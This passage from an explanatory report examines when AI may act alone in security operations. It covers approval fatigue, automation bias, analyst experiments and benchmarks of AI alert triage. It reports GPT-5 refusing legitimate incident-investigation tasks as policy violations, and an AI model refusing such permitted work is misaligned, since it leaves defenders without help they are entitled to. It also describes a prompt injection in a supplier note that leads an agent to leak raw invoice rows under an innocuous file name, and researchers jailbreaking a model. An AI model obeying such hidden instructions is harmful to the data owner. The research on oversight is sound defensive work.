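Badlani and Bansal recommend deciding whether software may act alone by how hard the action would be to undo if the alert was wrong, not by how severe the alert is. Severity mostly describes the harm an attack could do, which affects *L*, while reversibility affects *C*. The employee and the clinician could set off the same alert with the same severity score, yet the threshold is 1% for the employee and 71% for the clinician.

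Software that decides whether to act by an alert's severity can do too little or too much. Groups that break in and hand over access often begin with a low-impact infection, and Mandiant warns that such "minor" alerts can very quickly turn into major compromises. Software allowed to act only on severe alerts would leave that infection alone, even though isolating one laptop for an hour would cause little disruption. And if it acted on every severe alert, a false alarm could shut down a server on which the whole business depends.

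How reversible an action is depends partly on the organisation. Badlani and Bansal give the example of revoking a credential, which is trivial to undo if the company reissues credentials automatically but effectively irreversible if the user needs a support ticket and two working days. They would let only people isolate a live production system, whereas Ghanem would let software do it if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore the system. On his view, a company that improves its recovery procedures can safely give software more freedom, even if the AI becomes no more accurate.

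But undoing an action does not always undo the harm. An administrator can restore the clinician's account as easily as the employee's, but by then a patient may have missed the hours in which treatment would have worked. A company that records only how quickly it can unlock an account would treat the two suspensions alike.

### Who pays for mistakes

Critics of acting first can point out that the people who set the rule do not bear all of the harm it causes. Ghanem's envelope is for actions that the organisation can reverse on a timescale it can tolerate, but the person locked out may be less able to tolerate the delay. If software wrongly suspends an hourly contractor, the company may count ten minutes of support time and ignore her lost wages. It would then underestimate *C* and suspend accounts too readily. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where the threshold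 for treatment depends on how heavily the decision-maker weighs the treatment's harms. If counting everyone's losses raised *C* from £2,000 to £20,000, the threshold for suspending an ordinary employee's account would rise from 1% to 9%.

Waiting also harms people who had no say in the decision, such as customers whose records an intruder copies while a suspension request waits for human approval. Advocates can add that writing the rule in advance gives the company time to count everyone's losses, but the company could still leave out the wages a suspended contractor would lose.

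Attackers could also provoke false alarms on purpose. The first alarm in SENTINEL-RL goes off when one computer starts more than 25 logins within ten seconds. Anyone who controls a computer on the network could trigger it. If a company suspended accounts on that signal alone, an intruder could lock out 500 employees and, at £2,000 each, cost the company £1 million without stealing anything. Past data would not reveal this risk, because the attacker changes how often such alerts are false.

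Bounded autonomy contains some of the damage. With a limit of 20 suspensions an hour, the intruder could cause £40,000 of losses in the first hour, and a supervisor would have that time to notice and use the stop control. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also require their software to have evidence from at least two distinct sources before it reaches a verdict, which makes the evidence harder to fake. Ghanem would allow the machine only to advise where attackers can influence the inputs and no independent check exists.

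An intruder who knows about the hourly limit could still use it up with decoys and then take over the account they wanted. The alert for that account would join the decoys in the queue for human approval, and the reviewer might have dismissed dozens of false alarms before reaching it.

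## The case that human approval often fails to protect

If that reviewer dismisses the real alert as well, the records will show that a person considered the intrusion and chose to leave the account open. Critics of approval requirements say this happens often, and that approval prevents few errors but records a person as responsible for them. The reviewer ends up in the "moral crumple zone" that Kandikatla and Radeljić warn about.

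Mitchell and colleagues give the main statement of this position. They argue that supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers. They want developers and employers to keep oversight but design it around what people can realistically do.

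An approval log is weak evidence of whether review is working. Suppose software proposes 150 suspensions a week and 15 of them are mistakes. A careful reviewer approves all the correct ones and rejects 12 of the mistakes, for an approval rate of 92%. A careless reviewer also approves all the correct ones but rejects only 3 of the mistakes, for a rate of 98%. The careless reviewer locks out nine more innocent users every week, but the approval rates differ by only six percentage points.

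### Automation bias

An analyst who reads "account compromised" before opening the logs may start looking for evidence that fits. If the accountant signed in through a VPN, the analyst may think an intruder used it to hide, even if the accountant always connects that way. Mitchell and colleagues list a related bias called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's answer more readily when they see it before forming their own. They add that people make routine decisions quickly, by rules of thumb, and do not easily switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task.

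*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people doing security tasks with an LLM, found that some gave up a correct first answer when the model was confidently wrong. Others ignored correct advice, often because it lacked conviction or clarity. A confident tone is therefore a problem in itself, and respondents to the SANS survey covered by Help Net Security named confident but wrong output as one of AI's main failures. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared two focus groups, one with an LLM and one without. The model made routine decisions more accurate but increased automation bias, especially among people who scored lower on resilience. The link to resilience is tentative because the study had only two groups.

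Some people are more prone to automation bias than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. An estimated 8.3% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed it, compared with 18.2% of the general public. The gap may be due to the cadets' training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

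### Repeated approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some of the best data on approval fatigue, the inattention that repeated requests produce. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these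 two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and now uses the automated check by default, so the result favors its product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and each request interrupted their work. A SOC analyst, whose job is to decide whether something is dangerous, would probably do better than 13.6%. But testers who saw the command early in a session still missed it five times out of six, so fatigue within a session can explain only part of the failure.

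In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use such agents in their own work described similar habits. Some said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. A manager who sees approval rates rise might conclude that staff have learned to trust the AI, when they may only be trying to keep up.

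### Too little time or information

Even an attentive reviewer can't reject a bad request if the evidence against it isn't in the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request shows an allowed recipient and an ordinary file name, but it doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

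Hossain and colleagues tested how much showing people more information would help them judge requests. They assigned each of 80 unpaid volunteers to one of four displays, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
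| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers given the most information approved less than half as many unsafe requests as those given the least, but still approved nearly a quarter of them. They also took twice as long. Review in a SOC is harder in at least one respect. Only one or two requests in a hundred may be dangerous, so a reviewer has less reason to expect the next one to be.

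Time limits make the information problem worse. SENTINEL-RL's 6.3 seconds from detection to approval is less time than these volunteers spent on a short description. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of several agents working together. Mitchell and colleagues point out that overseeing even one agent may mean following its plan, its choice of tools, its instructions to them and its messages to other software, all produced faster than anyone can read.

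### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, leaving them less prepared when it fails. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her warning that automated systems supervised by former manual operators "are riding on their skills", which later generations may lack. In a SOC, a new analyst who has only ever approved AI summaries may not notice an omission that an analyst who has investigated a thousand suspicious logins by hand can recognize.

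There is little direct evidence from SOCs. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of analyst training, notes that analysts can lose their skill with a tool once they stop using it, for instance after changing jobs. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports on a study by Swimlane, a security automation vendor, in which AI cut repetitive work but some staff felt their careers might suffer. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, argues that overreliance on AI could erode the critical thinking that teams need when they have no playbook, but this is a practitioner's opinion.

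*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites at least three empirical studies of skill loss. Two come from AI companies, although the findings do not serve those companies' commercial interests. In one of these, Anthropic accepted that junior engineers who rely on AI may not develop the skills they need to check AI-written code.

However, participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* who started with the LLM did better on later tasks without it, so people can also learn from using a model. The effect depends heavily on what work analysts hand over. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers a ten-month trial in which 45 SOC analysts asked ChatGPT-4 just over 3,000 questions, mostly about routine, low-risk tasks. That is about seven questions a month each, probably too few to weaken anyone's judgement. An analyst whose AI investigates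 every alert relies on it far more, and any damage to their judgement could take years to show.

### Experiments on analysts who work with AI

The most informative security experiment is Microsoft's trial of an AI agent that sorts suspected phishing emails (fraudulent messages that try to trick the recipient). Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and was paid partly based on speed and accuracy. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and knew roughly how often the agent was right. The remaining 59 received the emails sorted by the agent, with suspected phishing first, but did not know that AI was involved.

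The agent judged every email in the original collection correctly, so Bono created errors by attaching a false verdict and a plausible explanation to some emails. Every queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email it had supposedly judged malicious. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with the control group.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts correct, with the agent | Analysts correct, without it |
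|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. The analysts were professionals doing a familiar job for performance pay, conditions under which the survey of explainable-AI studies found automation bias weakest. The order of the emails may explain some of the difference, because the control group saw them in random order, while the other analysts saw the wrongly cleared email among a long run of harmless ones.

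Analysts using the agent were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a false accusation, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. This matters for suspensions, where the reviewer's job is to catch false accusations. But analysts rejected only about half of the false accusations, with or without the agent, so requiring their approval would have caught some mistakes and let many through.

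Bono's headline results are much more favourable, but they are based on the assumption that the agent closes every email it considers harmless and people review only the rest. Under that assumption, analysts found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on how accurate the agent was and how common phishing was. Most of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had cleared. When analysts read the whole queue, those with the agent took about 11% less time, a difference that could easily be chance. With a perfect agent, the F1 score, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.53 to 0.93. With an 80% accurate agent, it rose to 0.77, while the share of malicious emails caught fell from 79% to 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

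A second security experiment found that AI assistance improved both speed and accuracy. For *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two alerts, either with Dropzone AI's product or by hand with Amazon's and Microsoft's standard tools. The AI group was 45% faster on an alert about unauthorised access to stored files and 61% faster on one about a series of failed logins. Dropzone AI supported the project and is a corporate member of the association, but the association states that the company had no influence on the content.

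The size of the accuracy gain is unclear. The association reports improvements of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% with AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may use different measures. Both groups' work became less thorough between the two alerts, by 16% with AI and 29% without it. Neither the association nor Dropzone AI describes a condition in which the AI was wrong, so the experiment is good evidence that correct help is useful but can't show whether analysts would notice the AI's mistakes.

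*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined that problem outside security. Non-expert members of the public did tasks that tested general knowledge, factual accuracy, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On questions where GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. On average, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct answers.

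Xu and colleagues also found that people working without help were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, even a perfect method of choosing between the person's answer and the model's would have corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors.

### Higher accuracy, more missed attacks

Average accuracy depends mostly on the common cases, and an AI that is usually right improves those. Take the emails that Microsoft's agent marked harmless, and let *e* be the share that are really malicious. In Bono's trial, seeing the verdict made analysts 21 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 29 points less accurate when it was wrong. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is therefore

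21(1 − *e*) − 29*e* = 21 − 50*e*.

This is positive when *e* is below 42%. Bono told the analysts that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong. At that rate, 1,000 cleared emails would include 50 malicious ones. Analysts working alone would judge 659 of the 1,000 correctly and miss about 9 attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts would judge 844 correctly and miss 23.

The verdicts prevent about 200 false alarms but cause about 14 more missed attacks, so they do more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a clumsy advertising scam probably isn't that bad, but missing an email that gives an intruder the payroll manager's password almost certainly is. A competent attacker will also try to write the kind of email that the agent clears.

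Bono recommends that people stop reviewing the emails that the agent considers harmless, because they tend to agree with it. That would save a great deal of time, but analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had missed, or 27 of the 50 in the example, reading about 37 emails for each one they caught. Whether an organisation should stop these reviews depends on how accurate the AI is without a person and what else the analysts could do with the time.

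### Designing better review

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and doubt that any of them is enough alone. One is for the analyst to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from anchoring hers and leaves a record of how often the two disagree. They base the proposal on earlier experiments in which making people think first reduced overreliance, though people may like such systems less. Analysts could still abandon a correct judgement, as some participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* did. A SOC could therefore send cases where the analyst and the AI disagree to a second analyst before anyone acts. A second review takes more staff time, so it suits a public accusation better than a password reset.

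A reviewer could also see the evidence for and against a proposed action instead of a single verdict. In Microsoft's trial, each wrong clearance came with an explanation of why the email was harmless and no argument that it might be harmful. Showing a second option may not be enough, however. Xu and colleagues found that participants fixed on the model's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The best display in Hossain and colleagues' study quotes the user's original instruction, states what the action would do and links to the supporting records, but leaves the verdict to the reviewer. Reviewers approved unsafe actions about 8 percentage points less often with this display than with a plain log of the same facts, though the plausible range ran from 20 points less often to 4 points more often. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that reviewers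 need the facts, but only weak evidence for any particular way of presenting them.

Managers can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the analysts catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted cases canaries. The method exposes poor review, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether it improves attention afterwards. A single miss in a small test means little, because an analyst who catches 80% of attacks has only a one-in-three chance of catching five planted ones in a row. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting canaries is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data in performance reviews, and that people may learn to optimize for the score.

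Caseload limits address fatigue directly, as do breaks and rotation between tasks. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports a limit, although no one in it was randomly assigned a lighter load. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People seem to engage more when they have one substantial decision to make instead of fifty small ones, although plans may also simply leave more to disagree with. But a SOC with a firm limit must either hire more reviewers or let some actions go ahead without approval.

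Defenders of human approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and still conclude that organisations should respond to bad review by improving it. If analysts approve bad requests because the screen hides the relevant facts, the organisation should change the screen. According to Ndichu and colleagues, several SOC studies found that a clear structure for investigations and modest changes in procedure make analysts' work better and more consistent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a working SOC where an AI companion gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report, while the analyst makes the final decision. This leaves analysts more time for judgement and keeps the decision with someone who knows the organisation.

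Mitchell and colleagues also want better tools, but they reply that explanations rely on the same critical thinking that heavy use of AI weakens, and that no display can fix an exhausting shift or a bonus for clearing the queue. Employers would have to change those as well. The defenders' argument does not apply to an organisation that will not pay for any of these changes. Such an organisation should compare its actual reviewers, under their real workload, with an automated check.

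Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reserving approval for such cases would reduce requests but leave reviewers with rare, difficult decisions and little everyday practice, as Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues, like Badlani and Bansal, therefore propose that analysts regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. The SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* offered its companion only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, which also gives newcomers time to learn to investigate by hand.

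## How well AI judges security alerts on its own

An organisation that replaces its reviewers with an automated check needs to know how often the check is wrong when nobody corrects it. Trials of AI-assisted analysts do not measure this. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the agent judged every email correctly until Bono added errors, but a suspicious email contains much of the evidence needed to judge it. For many other alerts, the AI first has to find the evidence in several sets of logs.

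### How an agent investigates an alert

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple agent that shows the usual steps. It starts with an alert about a web server, labelled only "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query counts recent events and lists the most active internet addresses. A language model reads the alert and these totals, then plans further searches. It can choose up to four from a prepared list, write one of its own, and look for keywords such as "failure" in text logs. Ordinary software runs the searches and blocks any that would alter data. The model then summarises the results, which in one run included 286 failed logins to a single user's account. It gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of searches. In a working security operations centre (SOC), a benign verdict would close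 the alert, and a malicious or uncertain verdict would send it to a person.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran the agent 100 times with each of four small models on half an hour of logs from an attack. Without the searches, no model recognised the attack in any run. With the searches, the models recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs. On logs from a half-hour with no attack, the models wrongly reported one in 2 of 400 runs, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" all 100 times, so a person would have had to check every one of its cases. The experiment is good evidence that searching helps, but it included only one attack, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such agents are in general.

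### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied a whole queue of alerts by simulating a 200-person company with systems like those Google has described publicly. The simulation included attacks and harmless activity that looks like them, such as nightly backups. Conventional software combined weak warning signs about the same person or machine into alerts. Over a day and a half, it raised 114 alerts, 49 of them false, and detected 39 of 73 attacks.

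One of two Gemini models then judged each alert. It received up to 25 of the events behind the alert and some facts about the people and devices involved. If it labeled the alert "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closed. Canale also tried letting the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the conventional software's risk score was below 0.9. In another version, the model could search for more evidence.

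| Who judged the alerts | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost | Share of all attacks still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32.7 | none | none | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with stricter limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 0.41 |

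Canale tested Flash-lite, a small, cheap model, and Gemini 4, which belongs to Google's current generation but ran at a low reasoning setting. An attack can set off several alerts, so it counts as lost only if no alert about it remains. Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that the conventional software had detected. No answer cited an event that was missing from the material supplied, so invented evidence did not cause these losses.

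Gemini 4 closed 44 false alarms and 12 real attacks, or about four false alarms for each attack, which is a very bad ratio. But the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. Suppose a SOC has 1,000 flagged alerts, of which 10 are attacks, much as in the earlier base-rate example. At roughly the same error rates, the model would close 891 of the 990 false alarms and 3 of the 10 attacks. Investigating the remaining 106 alerts would take just over two analysts a shift, instead of 21. More than 99% of the model's closures would be correct, and a manager who saw only that figure might not realise that the model had closed three of the ten attacks.

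Whether this is acceptable depends on what the SOC would do otherwise. A team that investigates every alert carefully would miss three of the ten attacks if it adopted the model. A team that investigates only 37% of its alerts, the average in the Ponemon survey, would find about four of the ten if it chose alerts at random. The model leaves seven in the queue. Analysts choose better than chance, so the model's advantage would be smaller, but it could still help a badly overloaded team.

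Canale's recommended design gives the model less to decide. Better detection software connects evidence about related accounts and machines, and sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Over three more simulated periods, it detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, the model lost four attacks. These results support letting software close some alerts without individual approval, if people set firm limits first. But the limits cannot help with attacks that never raise an alert. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks.

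Missed attacks also reduce the benefit of acting quickly. When Canale let software contain attacks based on the model's verdicts, the software stopped 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes. Human review of every alert took a median of 28.7 minutes but stopped 32 attacks.

### When a search finds nothing

Most of Canale's tests supplied the evidence with the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find the evidence themselves. The agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to investigate 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. Of these, 225 (18%) came from the attack. The study compared five common ways of organising the work, such as answering after a few searches, taking a majority vote of three investigations, or having the model review its own answer. The best dismissed 40% of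 the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70%.

Many of these errors followed searches that returned no records. One agent, which chose each search based on the previous one, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong machine, time or name. The agents rarely checked which. Dismissing an alert after finding no records was still usually correct, because most alerts were harmless. Investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts and 211 wrong dismissals of attack alerts.

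Asking the model to check its work made its decisions less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first form, most of the changes came from reinterpreting the same evidence.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the decision or orders more searches. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough, and it treats a search that finds nothing as inconclusive.

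With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five methods. Only about 12 of the 230 alerts it sent were false alarms, so most of this extra work was worthwhile. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, so a security operations center with 4,330 alerts a day would pay roughly $470 a day.

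The stricter rules for gathering evidence may have mattered more than the argument between agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, but adding the other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one.

AIDA's results would look different in a live SOC. It wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real attacks, would send people almost 1,200 false alarms daily. The attack alerts in the test were also unusually easy to separate from the rest. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Someone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts without AI by forwarding every alert from those two rules. Website scans accounted for all but five of the attack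 alerts, and AIDA missed four of those five, including one about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to establish an error rate, and in a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA missed only 1 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

### Longer investigations and system records

Deciding whether an alert is real is easier than working out everything an intruder did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which address scanned the network and what file the victim downloaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5, from August 2025, averaged 81% and fully solved five. Early mistakes often caused later ones.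 For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file could not analyse it. GPT-5 also refused some tasks as policy violations until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A security operations centre could face similar refusals during an incident.

The same models did much better at triage when they received the relevant network traffic with each alert. GPT-5 judged 132 of 135 alerts correctly, missing 3 of 55 attacks and raising no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts. But 80 harmless alerts are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for live use. A model that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless alerts on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80.

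*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that models were often too suspicious. The study gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, records of what programs had done on Windows and Linux computers. In the part based on a US defence research exercise, every model recognised all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless sections of the records, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. GPT-5 mini did exactly as well as GPT-5.

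Nineteen false alarms each came from at least four of the five models, and in 18 of these the models' explanations relied heavily on names. For instance, they mistook a scheduled task called "clear_logs" for an intruder covering their tracks. When the models had to identify an intruder's connections to other machines, however, even the best of them missed most, finding only 7 of 19.

GPT-4.1 dismissed too many attacks in one test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged too many harmless programs as malicious in another. The tests used different models, instructions and data, so a SOC can't assume its own AI will make the same kind of error as a model in a published test.

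### Weak reasoning and missing facts

Some of these errors will probably become rarer as models improve. In the tests by Jajodia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, ran out of turns on 63% of the questions, often because it repeated the same commands. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out on about 5% or fewer. GPT-4o, also from 2024, answered 58% of the questions per incident on average, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Better models should also be less easily misled by a file's name or an empty search. Apart from Canale's, the main results here come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may well overstate current models' errors.

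But a better model cannot supply a fact it never receives, such as the backup schedule in the SOC manager's example. Tsegai and colleagues found three attack alerts whose log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and process ID, and AIDA missed all three. Anand and colleagues found four shared false alarms that were hard to judge without outside information, including switching off a computer's integrity checks and changing Outlook's spam settings. An intruder or an administrator with a good reason might do either, and the records did not contain the reason.

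Canale's experiments help separate the two kinds of error. With the same evidence, replacing flash-lite with Gemini 4 raised the share of attacks still detected from 0.30 to 0.37. Without information about people and devices, flash-lite's share fell from 0.30 to 0.21. Gemini 4's share rose from 0.37 to 0.67, with the same number of false alarms, when it received alerts from the better detection software. Part of that gain came from attacks that the older software had never detected, so the gain does not measure the model's judgement alone. Still, a SOC with poor data may gain more from better data than from a newer model. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to account roles, approved maintenance and records of planned changes.

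### What a confidence score is worth

A SOC might let AI close only the alerts it is confident are harmless. This works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the alerts it labels harmless with 99% confidence turn out to be attacks.

Models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. In one of AIDA's investigations, the first agent was 95% confident that seven logins to a mail account were an attack, but the logins were harmless and consistent with a mail program reconnecting. Canale trained several small models that gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because all their training examples did. A rule that let them close alerts only at 0.9 or above therefore had no effect.

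Canale also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them did no better on this measure than always saying 50%.

Confidence ratings are not reliably comparable between models. Anand and colleagues asked models to rate activity as low, medium or high suspicion and counted only "high" as an accusation. Counting "medium" as well made most models less accurate, but it improved GPT-5's results on unprocessed logs in almost every task. A SOC that replaces its model therefore has to recheck its thresholds.

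Even a calibrated score needs a threshold that reflects the cost of mistakes. Suppose investigating an alert costs £10 and missing an attack costs £100,000. Closing the alert without investigating is cheaper on average only if the probability of an attack is below 10 / 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. The AI would have to be more than 99.99% confident that the alert was harmless. If it closed alerts at a calibrated 90% confidence, about one in ten of them would be an attack.

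Such a high level of confidence takes a lot of work to check. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed alerts are attacks, a SOC would have to investigate about 30,000 of them and find no attacks, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but has not tested this. In the recommended design, most of the protection comes from restricting which alerts the model may close.

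### From test data to a working SOC

Very little evidence comes from live use. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, published up to April 2026, and found only nine that used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC. Two of the nine involved language models: a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant and the CSIRO trial of ChatGPT-4. Both trials studied people using AI, and neither measured how accurately a model judges alerts alone.

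Test data usually contains far too many attacks. They made up 57% of the alerts in Canale's first simulation, 41% in the triage test by Jajodia and colleagues and 18% in AIDA's main test, compared with 0.01% in the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. Researchers also rarely test a system in more than one organisation. Ndichu and colleagues found only one core study that did, and they warn that models trained in one SOC consistently do worse in others. A model may learn that a certain computer is always harmless because it runs the company's own security scans. Because most benchmarks do not capture the full complexity of a SOC, Ndichu and colleagues advise treating reported results as upper bounds. They also note that researchers seldom publish failures.

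Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it would be in practice. Many use older models, and few include the staff records or maintenance schedules that a well-run SOC could connect to its AI. Canale's test used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, but no identity records or other logs. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the detection software found activity by the testers playing intruders only once.

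A SOC can measure its own AI's performance, but checking a random sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find missed attacks. Suppose the AI closes 90,000 alerts a day, three of which are real attacks, and analysts recheck 500 of them. They would find a missed attack about once every two months, by which time the AI would have closed about 180. Canale recommends regularly running simulated attacks through the whole system, including types that nobody used to tune it, and counting how many reach an analyst. If the AI closes three in ten attacks, 20 simulated attacks would almost certainly expose the problem in a day, as long as they resemble the attacks the organisation faces.

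## Suspending accounts: speed, mistakes and the right to human review

An organisation can use simulated attacks to measure how many intruders an AI misses, but not how many innocent people it locks out. It usually learns of those mistakes when someone complains, and the complaint then has to reach a person who can correct them. How likely that is depends on the kind of suspension. An employer disables an account because it thinks an intruder controls it, while a platform such as Instagram bans a user because it thinks the user has broken its rules.

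### An intruder or a rule-breaker

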